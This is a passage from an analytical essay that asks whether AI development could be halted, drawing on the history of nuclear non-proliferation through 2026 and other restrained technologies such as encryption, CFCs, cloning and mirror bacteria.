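Barnett and colleagues rely heavily on their claim about substitutes, because they use it to explain away the technologies people did forgo. Drago calls their position unfalsifiable. Whenever people leave a possible technology undeveloped, one can say afterwards that it offered no decisive advantage. Barnett and colleagues say roughly this about cloning in their essay.

The objection is fair about the history but less so about AI. Barnett and colleagues have said in advance that AI offers a decisive advantage and that people will therefore fully automate the economy, a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. But they can't cite the historical record as strong support unless they first say how to recognise a decisive advantage without looking at whether anyone built the technology.

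Drago's more constructive reply is that people can create substitutes on purpose. For a long time nothing could compete with fossil fuels on price. Governments and investors paid for renewable energy before it made commercial sense, and now it is competitive. He wants the same for AI, with systems that assist workers and very capable systems limited to one field, such as DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold.

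Barnett and colleagues think such systems won't be good enough to stop people wanting the alternative. For example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand factory-made robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Drago admits that he can't guarantee success. His case also rested partly on how poorly AI agents worked on their own in 2025, and it is no longer safe to rely on that weakness. A substitute could still reduce the temptation to build superintelligence by supplying many of its benefits, such as new medicines, though it would do less for a general who wants to outthink an enemy.

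### Can people forget how to build something?

So far, both sides have mostly assumed that people keep any knowledge they gain. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, questioned this assumption for nuclear weapons, where it seems most obvious. Their argument depends on the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge, which Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* also uses. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, then store and copy it. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could. MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* gives the example of riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a list of instructions.

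Building an atomic bomb was hard even after the physics was clear, which suggests that it depended on more than explicit knowledge. The first plans for the Los Alamos laboratory, in 1942, allowed for 43 scientists, assistants and secretaries. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, its technical staff numbered about 3,000 less than three years later, because turning the idea into a working object raised so many practical problems.

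Copying was also hard. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but Soviet scientists still took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five, although more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Its team never found a way to cast the explosive charges precisely enough and filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Iraq later bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and software from Western companies, but it still had no bomb by 1991. A shortage of skilled people was one of the main reasons.

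American nuclear weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer needed about five years to become useful. By one estimate, the country had perhaps fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One of them had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design work stopped and these people retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would, in an important but qualified sense, have been uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would have to redo much of the original work.

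This argument needs large qualifications, most of which MacKenzie sets out himself. The Soviet and British projects had to produce their own plutonium, so it is hard to tell how much of their delay came from missing skills. The designers had an interest in stressing how much their own judgement mattered, since many of them were resisting a ban on nuclear tests. Every new nuclear state's first test also seems to have worked, which would be surprising if written knowledge counted for little. Of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, three did so faster. A future bomb project would know from the start that the task is possible, could recruit from the nuclear power industry, and might settle for a crude weapon.

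The need for tacit knowledge could still delay rearmament, and MacKenzie compares it to friction. If rebuilding an arsenal takes years of trial and error, intelligence agencies have a better chance of noticing in time. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) extends the idea to the whole system that supports the weapons, and proposes that states wind down its materials, institutions and skills together.

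### How much of AI is in people's heads?

AI looks much harder to uninvent than nuclear weapons. Its methods are mostly explicit, written down in papers and computer code. The finished product is also a file, so someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, whereas Fuchs could pass on only a description of a bomb. Trial and error is quicker too, because an engineer can test an idea on a small model the same afternoon, while each weapons test requires setting off an explosion in a desert.

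Still, companies pay researchers as if some of the knowledge were in their heads. Drago says AI has a worse talent shortage than any other field in recent memory, and reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was turned down, and raised the offer by about half a billion. These offers suggest that some of the knowledge is tacit, but they don't prove it. Some of what a top researcher knows is secret but could be written in an email, such as which of a hundred training recipes worked. The rest is more like the bomb designers' judgement, a sense of which experiments are worth running or why a huge training run has started to go wrong. Nobody seems to have measured how much of a researcher's knowledge is of this second kind.

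It may also be shrinking. If AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, as Amodei says, models are acquiring some of the skill, and people can copy models.

Know-how of this kind would matter most in a long halt that covered everyone, because research teams would break up and whoever restarted the work would begin some way behind where the last team stopped. It matters little when one company holds back alone, because its researchers can take what they know to a rival.

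## What does the spread of nuclear weapons show?

A lack of skills slowed the countries that copied the atomic bomb but didn't stop them. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and both sides of the argument about AI cite that number. People who doubt that prevention works compare it with the one country that had the bomb in 1945, while people who think it can work compare it with the 15 to 25 that President John F. Kennedy warned of in 1963.

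The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began under army control in August 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. It cost about $2 billion (more than $30 billion in today's money) and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. Most of the money went on factories that made enriched uranium and plutonium. The design laboratory at Los Alamos took only about 4% of the budget.

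Nobody with the power to stop the project to build the first atomic bomb tried to. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish their results on nuclear fission in journals, because he feared a German bomb, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. Szilard then helped persuade President Roosevelt to take up the research. So the first bomb shows that a rich government can create a very difficult technology in three years if it wants to, but it is weak evidence about whether anyone could have prevented it.

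Other countries followed, at first quickly and then slowly.

| Country | First test, or first weapon if there was no acknowledged test | Years after the first American test |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 |
| France | 1960 | 15 |
| China | 1964 | 19 |
| Israel | about 1967 | 22 |
| India | 1974 | 29 |
| South Africa | about 1979 | 34 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 53 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 61 |

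After the United States built the bomb in 1945, four more countries got it in the next 19 years, five in the following 42, and none in the 20 years since. Spying helped the early followers somewhat. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that even an AI project with security as tight as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas, and that rivals would stay close behind.

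### The plan to stop the spread at the start

In June 1946, while only the United States had the bomb, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American government plan to keep everyone else from getting one. The plan grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which American officials and scientists had written earlier that year. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, drawing on a 2021 study by the historian Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, describes a plan under which countries would surrender the technology to an international organisation, which would control the raw materials and carry out all dangerous nuclear activities itself.

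Allowing only the international body to own enrichment plants would have made cheating easier to recognise, because any secret national plant would have been a violation whatever its purpose. When governments may own plants, inspectors have to work out what each one is for.

The two sides disagreed about who should make the first concession. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was running, and Baruch insisted that no great power could veto punishment for a country that cheated. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone settled the details of inspection. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan couldn't work without Soviet consent. According to the same review, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Soviet Union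 saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance.

The Soviet suspicion was reasonable. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb and the Soviets might not have. Stalin had also ordered a crash programme in August 1945, so he had an alternative to signing. Zaidi and Dafoe find that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology is dangerous enough, but that this support can be tenuous and cynical.

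The failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan, which many AI researchers take as a warning against ambitious treaties, is only one case, and the plan was a hard one to accept. It asked a mistrustful Soviet Union to stop its bomb program about three years before it succeeded, and to take the United States at its word in the meantime. A plan that required both sides to make concessions at the same pace might also have failed, but the Baruch Plan didn't test that.

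### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, Kennedy told reporters that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. The actual number in 1975 was seven, counting Israel, which has never acknowledged its weapons, and India, which had tested a device it called peaceful.

Kennedy was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests, so he had a reason to stress the danger of going without one, and his warning applied only if such efforts failed. Prevention should not get credit for the whole gap between his figures and the actual number of nuclear-armed countries, because some of the countries he was worried about might never have wanted a bomb.

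It is more informative to start with the countries that showed some interest. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 that at least explored the possibility of a weapons programme. Of these, 17 launched one and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. (Another summary of Bleek's paper puts the number of launched programmes at 16.)

The exact counts depend on judgement. *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) also divides the path to the bomb into three stages, but governments hide what they are doing, and it is often unclear when idle interest became a project. In the codebook for another dataset, Jo and Gartzke give Australia no programme of its own because they treat its work with Britain in the 1950s as a British-led project. They also leave out Egypt because they judge that its ambitions never became a programme.

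By Bleek's count, 14 countries stopped pursuing nuclear weapons before launching a programme, and only seven stopped afterwards. Most governments that launched a programme succeeded. Those that stopped earlier had spent little, and few of their officials or scientists had careers that depended on the bomb.

South Africa is the only country to have given up a nuclear arsenal it built itself. It made six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the warheads left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up. Several other countries, including Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan, abandoned their efforts before they had a weapon.

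These numbers allow a rough estimate of how likely an interested country is to build a bomb in any one year. Five of Bleek's 31 countries had the bomb by the end of 1964. The other 26 have since spent a combined total of about 1,400 years without it, and five of them acquired it in that time. That is a chance of about 0.4% per country per year.

This is a crude average that treats Sweden and Iraq alike. With 22 such countries, a yearly chance of 0.4% each gives slightly more than even odds that at least one builds a bomb in the next ten years. At the same rate, there would be about a one-in-five chance of a gap between new nuclear states as long as the one since North Korea's first test. The gap is therefore only mild evidence that the yearly chance has fallen.

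### What slowed the spread

Designing a bomb was probably not the main obstacle even in the 1960s. In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country with no experience could do it. The laboratory hired physicists with new doctorates and no background in weapons to design a nuclear explosive from published information alone. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts judged credible. They never built it, and the exercise left out the most expensive step, obtaining plutonium or enriched uranium.

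For a long time, only a very large industrial plant could make fissile material. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a comparison in which early enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A plant that large is hard to hide. Advanced chips are the nearest counterpart in AI.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Inspectors compare a country's records with the material on site, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. They can't physically stop a government from taking its own uranium for a bomb, but they raise the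 chance that other governments find out before the bomb is built.

Inspecting declared sites worked badly in Iraq, where scientists worked on a bomb elsewhere during the 1980s. After the Gulf War of 1991 exposed the programme, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement that lets inspectors look more widely in the countries that accept it.

The treaty's effectiveness is disputed. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues against a similar treaty for AI on the grounds that there were five recognised nuclear states when governments ratified the NPT and four more have acquired the bomb since. But Israel probably had a weapon before the treaty existed, and Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. North Korea is the only country to have joined as a non-nuclear state and then built a bomb. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

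That record somewhat overstates the treaty's effect, because a government that badly wants the bomb has a good reason not to sign. The Washington Free Beacon is more convincing when it says that American power did more than the treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Most American allies did not build the bomb because they believed the United States would defend them, and Israel built its arsenal when American support was uncertain.

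The United States could also threaten to withdraw its protection from allies that sought nuclear weapons. In the 1970s it pressed South Korea to abandon its weapons programme, and it did the same to Taiwan, which finally stopped in 1988. Both depended on the United States for their defence, so building the bomb might have left them less secure.

Peaceful nuclear technology can create a similar dependence. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to pursue weapons, even though having reactors and nuclear engineers might be expected to increase the temptation. It attributes this to the political obstacles that such programmes bring. A country that buys reactors and fuel from abroad attracts more scrutiny and has more to lose from sanctions.

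Military strikes have a mixed record of stopping nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret programme. That programme ended only after Iraq lost a war and inspectors dismantled the equipment. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria doesn't appear to have rebuilt it. An air strike can destroy a reactor but may give the country more reason to replace it, so the strike's value depends on whether the attacker can find and destroy the replacement.

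### Could most countries build a bomb if they wanted one?

The nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp thinks the emphasis on controlling technology is out of date. Early enrichment plants were enormous, but in the 1960s engineers developed a basic gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine for enriching uranium, which is much easier to make. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all countries could make one without foreign help or any material that exporters could withhold. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on studies that the American and British governments had kept secret. A small centrifuge plant is also extremely hard to detect.

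Fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on Kemp's research. Kemp says technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. The machines didn't need to improve after that, because countries' own industries kept getting better. MIT News reports that he also found today's policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes.

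If Kemp is right, dozens of countries could have built a bomb and chose not to. This fits broader data showing that 31 countries developed the technical capacity to build nuclear weapons between 1939 and 2012, and only ten built them. In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) quote Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, who said that building a bomb there "would be stupid" because Brazil faced no threats. His navy was developing centrifuges at the time. Kemp concludes that institutions should return to working on motives, such as the fears that make a government want a bomb.

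This explains Brazil and Sweden well but Libya and Iraq poorly. Libya wanted a bomb for decades and bought centrifuges from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it never got a working plant before it gave up in 2003. Iraq wanted a bomb at least as much and spent heavily, but never built one. Even when competent engineers can reproduce a design, a government may fail to build it if it manages its engineers badly or its suppliers face arrest. Export controls seem to have mattered most for these countries, which had strong motives and weak industries.

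Motives and controls are also harder to separate than Kemp's conclusion suggests. A government may decide against a bomb because it feels safe, or because it expects sanctions, the loss of an ally or an air strike. In the second case, it has the technology but lacks the will to build a bomb, partly because of efforts to prevent it. Historians can't easily tell which reason applied by looking at the outcome, since no bomb is built in either case.

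Even so, Kemp's evidence weakens the case that denial will last. It also weakens the common opposing argument that a technology must spread once it becomes cheap. The cost of enriching enough uranium for a bomb has fallen enormously since 1945, but only ten countries have ever had nuclear weapons.

### The price of prevention

Milan, citing Kemp, reports that in 2014 a centrifuge plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year might have cost as little as $20 million. The Manhattan Project's enrichment plants cost hundreds of times more, adjusted for inflation. In the early 2020s, the IAEA spent roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards in more than 180 countries, about the price of two modern fighter jets.

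A year of inspections costs as much as several small plants, but this comparison makes prevention look like a worse bargain than it is, because a plant is only one part of a weapons programme. The builder also needs uranium, a weapon, a way to deliver it and years of secrecy, and above all has to withstand other countries' reaction. In 2013 Ali Vaez and Karim Sadjadpour of the Carnegie Endowment estimated that Iran's nuclear programme had cost the country well over $100 billion in lost oil revenue and foreign investment. If that is even roughly right, penalties can make a programme cost thousands of times as much as a small plant.

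Those penalties also burden the governments that impose them, mostly in ways that no safeguards budget covers. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that non-proliferation has taken decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation, and they call the toll enormous. American guarantees to allies add to the burden. They commit the United States to risk nuclear war to defend other countries, although it would probably have made some of these commitments even without the goal of non-proliferation.

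The greatest harm from trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons may come from mistakes. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, citing weapons of mass destruction, and found no active nuclear programme. The war cost hundreds of billions of dollars and killed a very large number of people. When a single undetected bomb counts as a disaster, governments will be under pressure to act on weak evidence, and they will sometimes be wrong.

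Kapoor and Narayanan think non-proliferation was at least somewhat enforceable, because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. They add that governments didn't need to rebuild the system every few years, which makes it sound more durable than it was. Governments had many years between repairs, but they did have to repair the system as would-be builders found ways around it. After India's test in 1974, exporting countries formed a group to coordinate controls on nuclear trade, and the discoveries in Iraq led to the wider inspections of the 1990s.

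### Where things stand in late 2026

The number of nuclear states has been stable for two decades, but the system that helped keep it stable has weakened. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the nine nuclear states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Russia and the United States hold about 83% of the usable warheads, and the treaty that capped their long-range weapons expired in February without a successor. SIPRI expects the world total, which has fallen since the end of the cold war, to start rising.

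North Korea shows what happens after prevention fails. SIPRI thinks it may have assembled about 60 warheads and has enough fissile material for at least 30 more. In August South Korea's defence minister put the number at 80 to 120, shortly after President Trump had said 57, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026). CNA's *IAEA members raise 'concern' over North Korea nuclear expansion* (2026) reports that the IAEA said in September it had identified another enrichment facility at the Yongbyon complex. After the agency's members criticised the weapons programme, North Korea called its nuclear status irreversible, according to CNA's *North Korea says its nuclear status is 'irreversible'* (2026).

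South Korea is also a test of Kemp's view that motives matter most. It has the industry to build a bomb and a neighbour that keeps adding to its arsenal. The Washington Free Beacon says an overwhelming majority of South Koreans want their country to have its own nuclear weapons, but Yonhap reports that the defence minister repeated that the government has no plan to acquire them. If South Korea came to doubt that the United States would defend it, that policy could change long before any export control made a difference.

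Iran's programme is harder to judge, because nobody outside the country knows what is left of it. A 2015 agreement limited Iran's enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60% purity, a short step from the 90% typical of weapons. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again in February 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

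The bombing also ended most inspections. The IAEA last put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kilograms, which the agency's director general has said could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors should check such material every month but haven't been able to verify it since June 2025. Iran says talks on monitoring can't go ahead while it is under threat of attack.

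Inspectors have also never seen the new enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. In November the agency told its members that it didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

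The strikes set Iran's nuclear program back somewhat, but the world lost much of its knowledge of Iran's uranium. They may still prove worthwhile if Iran can't rebuild. But if Iran has kept the uranium and can enrich it further at a small hidden site, the strikes will have removed the inspectors when they were most needed.

The NPT remains in force, but its members agree on little about what to do next. Diplomats from 130 countries met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026 to review it and failed to adopt a final document, as had happened at the previous two review conferences. A dispute over a sentence about Iran was an important reason, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States insisted that the text say Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the conference had dropped an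 earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

The conference's president called the outcome disastrous for the regime. But countries at the meeting expressed general support for the treaty, and they remain bound by it even though they failed to agree on a document. The damage is more likely to come slowly, as countries that gave up the option of a bomb partly in return for a promise of disarmament see the nuclear powers modernising and in some cases enlarging their arsenals.

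The history of nuclear weapons doesn't support the idea that people can prevent a powerful technology from being created, because the government best placed to build the bomb wanted it and built it. It does show that a technology can spread far more slowly than informed people fear, even after the basic physics has become public. Nuclear weapons have spread this slowly for more than 80 years, in large part because fissile material has stayed scarce. Any government can find a physicist able to sketch a bomb, but as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever obtained enough material to make one.

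## Which other technologies escaped control, and which were held back?

Most other technologies that governments have tried to stop had no bottleneck like fissile material. Some spread anyway, but others have stayed rare for decades, and the reasons vary.

### Britain's textile machines

In the late eighteenth century Britain had the best cotton-spinning machines in the world, and Parliament tried to keep other countries from getting them. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy 1973) counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against exporting machinery or letting skilled workers emigrate. Under an Irish act of 1785, anyone who persuaded a textile worker to emigrate risked a £500 fine and a year in prison. Parliament allowed workers to emigrate in the 1820s but restricted exports of machinery until 1843.

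Foreign manufacturers badly wanted the machines. In 1788 Pennsylvania awarded a mechanic named John Hague £100, and a newspaper report of the award helped persuade Samuel Slater to leave for America. Slater had been an apprentice in a Derbyshire cotton mill. He memorised as much of the machinery as he could, sailed in 1789, and had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island by 1791.

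For a while, skilled workers mattered more than the machines. Slater's new employers already owned a copy of an English spinning frame and couldn't get it to work. A spinning mule, a machine for finer yarn, reached Philadelphia in 1783, but the mechanic who tried to assemble it failed. As late as the 1820s, the Manchester engineer William Fairbairn told Parliament that the French had obtained English machines but had "failed in setting them to work". The London engineer Henry Maudslay thought foreigners needed only drawings, but Jeremy suspects he was judging them by his own workshop, which had precision tools they didn't yet have.

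Customs officers had little chance of stopping the machines. MPs heard in 1843 that exporters took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Officers could seize only some of the pieces, which were worthless alone, so the owners bought them back for almost nothing and exported them. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post based on Jeremy's research, adds that smugglers could buy insurance against discovery. By the time of the repeal, a speaker in the Lords was calling the ban "practically, a nullity" (Hansard). *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) also finds that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time.

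It is less clear how long the ban delayed other countries. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning frame in 1769, about two decades before Slater copied it. Garmon describes an English cloth manufacturer, Henry Wansey, who toured an American mill soon afterwards and found machines built there from British models. In Belgium, William Cockerill and his sons were building cotton-spinning equipment by 1799, according to Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*. But America also had few mechanics who could build the machines, which would have delayed it even without the ban. Britain probably gained some years from the ban. It was still Europe's most industrial country in the early 1870s, but nobody can say how much of that lead came from the ban.

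### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a weapon under its export rules, so companies could generally sell abroad only versions with short keys. Those keys were too weak, and in 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke one in about eight days with borrowed computer time.

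Banks, online shops and privacy campaigners wanted strong encryption, and copying it cost nothing. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon appeared overseas. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. Because US export rules treated printed books differently from software, his supporters published the program's code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. The US government dropped most of the export controls in 2000.

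The controls therefore failed to keep strong encryption from anyone who looked for it. They did affect other users, because the standard foreign versions of American web browsers had weak encryption for several years. In 2015, long after the rules had gone, security researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak keys of the 1990s.

A report by the research organisation RAND compares AI with encryption, nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering. The encryption comparison fits a trained model's weights well, since they are also a file that is easy to copy, but it fits the training of a new frontier model badly. That training requires a data centre, which Phil Zimmermann didn't need to write his encryption program, PGP.

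### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it set up no inspections. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Trager (2022) explains that some powerful countries thought these weapons less effective than others they already had, so checking each other's compliance seemed less essential.

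The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical business and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

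This case shows the risk of relying on informers. At the one-in-a-thousand yearly chance used earlier, a programme with 30,000 employees would produce about 30 informers a year, but the Soviet programme ran for about fifteen years before Pasechnik defected. People working for a police state face terrible penalties for talking, and many of Biopreparat's staff probably didn't know the organisation's overall purpose.

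Trager still thinks the convention did some good. Only one state, Syria, has recently claimed to possess biological weapons, and a respectable scientist couldn't admit to working on them. He accepts that nobody can know how many weapons there would have been without the treaty. His argument seems right about most countries, which had little use for such weapons and lost little by giving them up. But it gives no reason to think the convention would stop a government that wants a weapon and can pass its laboratories off as something else.

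### Cloned and gene-edited children

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and many governments soon banned human reproductive cloning. Nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a human baby. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, so early human cloning would probably have meant many miscarriages and sick infants. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced two cloned monkeys from 79 implanted embryos. That removed some of the doubt that cloning could work in primates, but it didn't start a rush to clone people.

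The bans are probably only part of the reason human reproductive cloning has been held back. Sandberg attributes their success to very low demand. A couple who can't conceive can try IVF or a donor, and few people want a baby who is one parent's genetic twin. Even in the United States, which has no federal law against reproductive cloning, no clinic offers it openly, though some states ban it and the Food and Drug Administration claims authority over it.

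Editing the genes of embryos has separate rules, which He Jiankui broke in 2018. The procedure needs only an ordinary fertility clinic and a modest laboratory, so outsiders had nothing unusual to notice. A few foreign scientists knew his plans and didn't stop him. The public found out that November, when a journalist found his entry in a clinical trial registry and he then announced that babies had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

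No other births from edited embryos have become publicly known since, apart from a third child from He's own project. So the norm he broke still seems to have discouraged others from doing the same. Most parents who carry a genetic disease also have a good alternative to editing, because clinics can test several embryos and implant a healthy one.

That restraint may not last. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. Demand could grow quickly if editing offers healthy parents something that embryo testing can't. A clinic could also move to a permissive country much more easily than a uranium enrichment plant could.

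### CFCs and the factories that went on using them

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production, and they later agreed to end it almost completely. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

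CFCs were profitable and nearly everyone used them, so low demand can't explain why the ban on them succeeded. The LessWrong post *what does it take to ban a thing* suggests that the ban was easier because only a few companies made CFCs, the chemicals brought in a small part of their revenue, and a large producer with a safer product stood to gain from the ban. The post relies on just one article about each ban it discusses, but this account broadly matches the standard history. The Montreal Protocol also gave countries financial reasons to join by restricting trade with those that stayed out and creating a fund to help poorer members switch.

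One large breach tested the system. By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, which foam makers had used for decades. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that its concentration in the air was falling too slowly to match those reports. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012, evidently because somebody was making it again.

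The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, approached Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them, across ten provinces, said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. Separately, scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the global increase in emissions to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and shut down illegal producers. By 2019, global emissions had fallen to about their level before the increase.

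A gas is unusually easy to police because the atmosphere carries it to monitoring stations that the violator doesn't control, but it still took about six years to discover the breach. That delay was tolerable because a few extra years of emissions set back the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, whereas a six-year delay in discovering an engineered pathogen could be disastrous.

### Mirror bacteria

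Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form of each molecule. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would consist of the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked in the journal *Science* that nobody ever create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe. These bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. The scientists feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognise them, and that natural predators might not control them. Some of the scientists had previously worked towards making mirror life. The group thought success was at least ten years away and would need a lot of money.

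Mirror life is close to an ideal test of whether people can prevent a technology from being created, because the call to prevent it came before anyone could create it. Conditions also favour prevention, since few laboratories have the skills, no company has a product that depends on a living mirror cell, and the builder would be in as much danger as everyone else. Scientists can also make useful mirror molecules, such as drugs that the body breaks down slowly, without making a whole organism.

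Researchers disagree mainly about how early to stop work on those molecules, because each improvement in making them could bring a mirror cell closer. Scientists met in Paris, Manchester and Singapore in 2025 to discuss the issue, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on creating mirror organisms. In 2026 restraint still appears to depend mainly on researchers and funders choosing to hold back, without a dedicated treaty. Two years without a mirror bacterium is weak evidence that voluntary restraint works, since nobody expected one so soon.

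In 1995, governments also agreed to a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, before any had been used in battle. Sandberg reports wide support for the ban and little apparent interest in the weapons, although armies have developed lasers that dazzle people, which may partly get around it. As with cloning, it is hard to separate the effect of the ban from the lack of demand.

### Three searches for more cases

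It is easy to pick individual cases to suit an argument, so larger collections are worth examining. Their compilers reached quite different conclusions, mostly because they looked for different things.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, looked for every large-scale prohibition of a technology in the last 1,000 years for *The Futility of Prohibition*, published in The Technium. He counted official orders by a nation, culture or religious group against a specific technology, and found about 40, including bans on guns in Japan and on ocean-going ships in Ming China. Most didn't last much longer than the technology would have stayed in fashion, and more recent bans were shorter. A technology banned in one place usually thrived in another. Kelly concludes that "prohibitions are in effect postponements".

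Kelly's chart of how long bans last is seriously flawed because it includes only bans that have ended. A ban that still holds, such as the one on CFCs, wouldn't appear. Suppose that in every period of history half of all bans last 10 years and half last 100. Among bans that began 200 years ago, all have ended, and their average length is 55 years. Among those that began 50 years ago, only the short ones have ended, so the average is 10 years. The chart would show bans getting shorter even though nothing had changed.

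*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas on the legal site Verfassungsblog, collects technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, whether or not anyone banned them. While the project was still in progress, Maas said that the underlying list had about 160 candidate cases, that many of them needed much more analysis, and that his ratings of the strength of the restraint were subjective.

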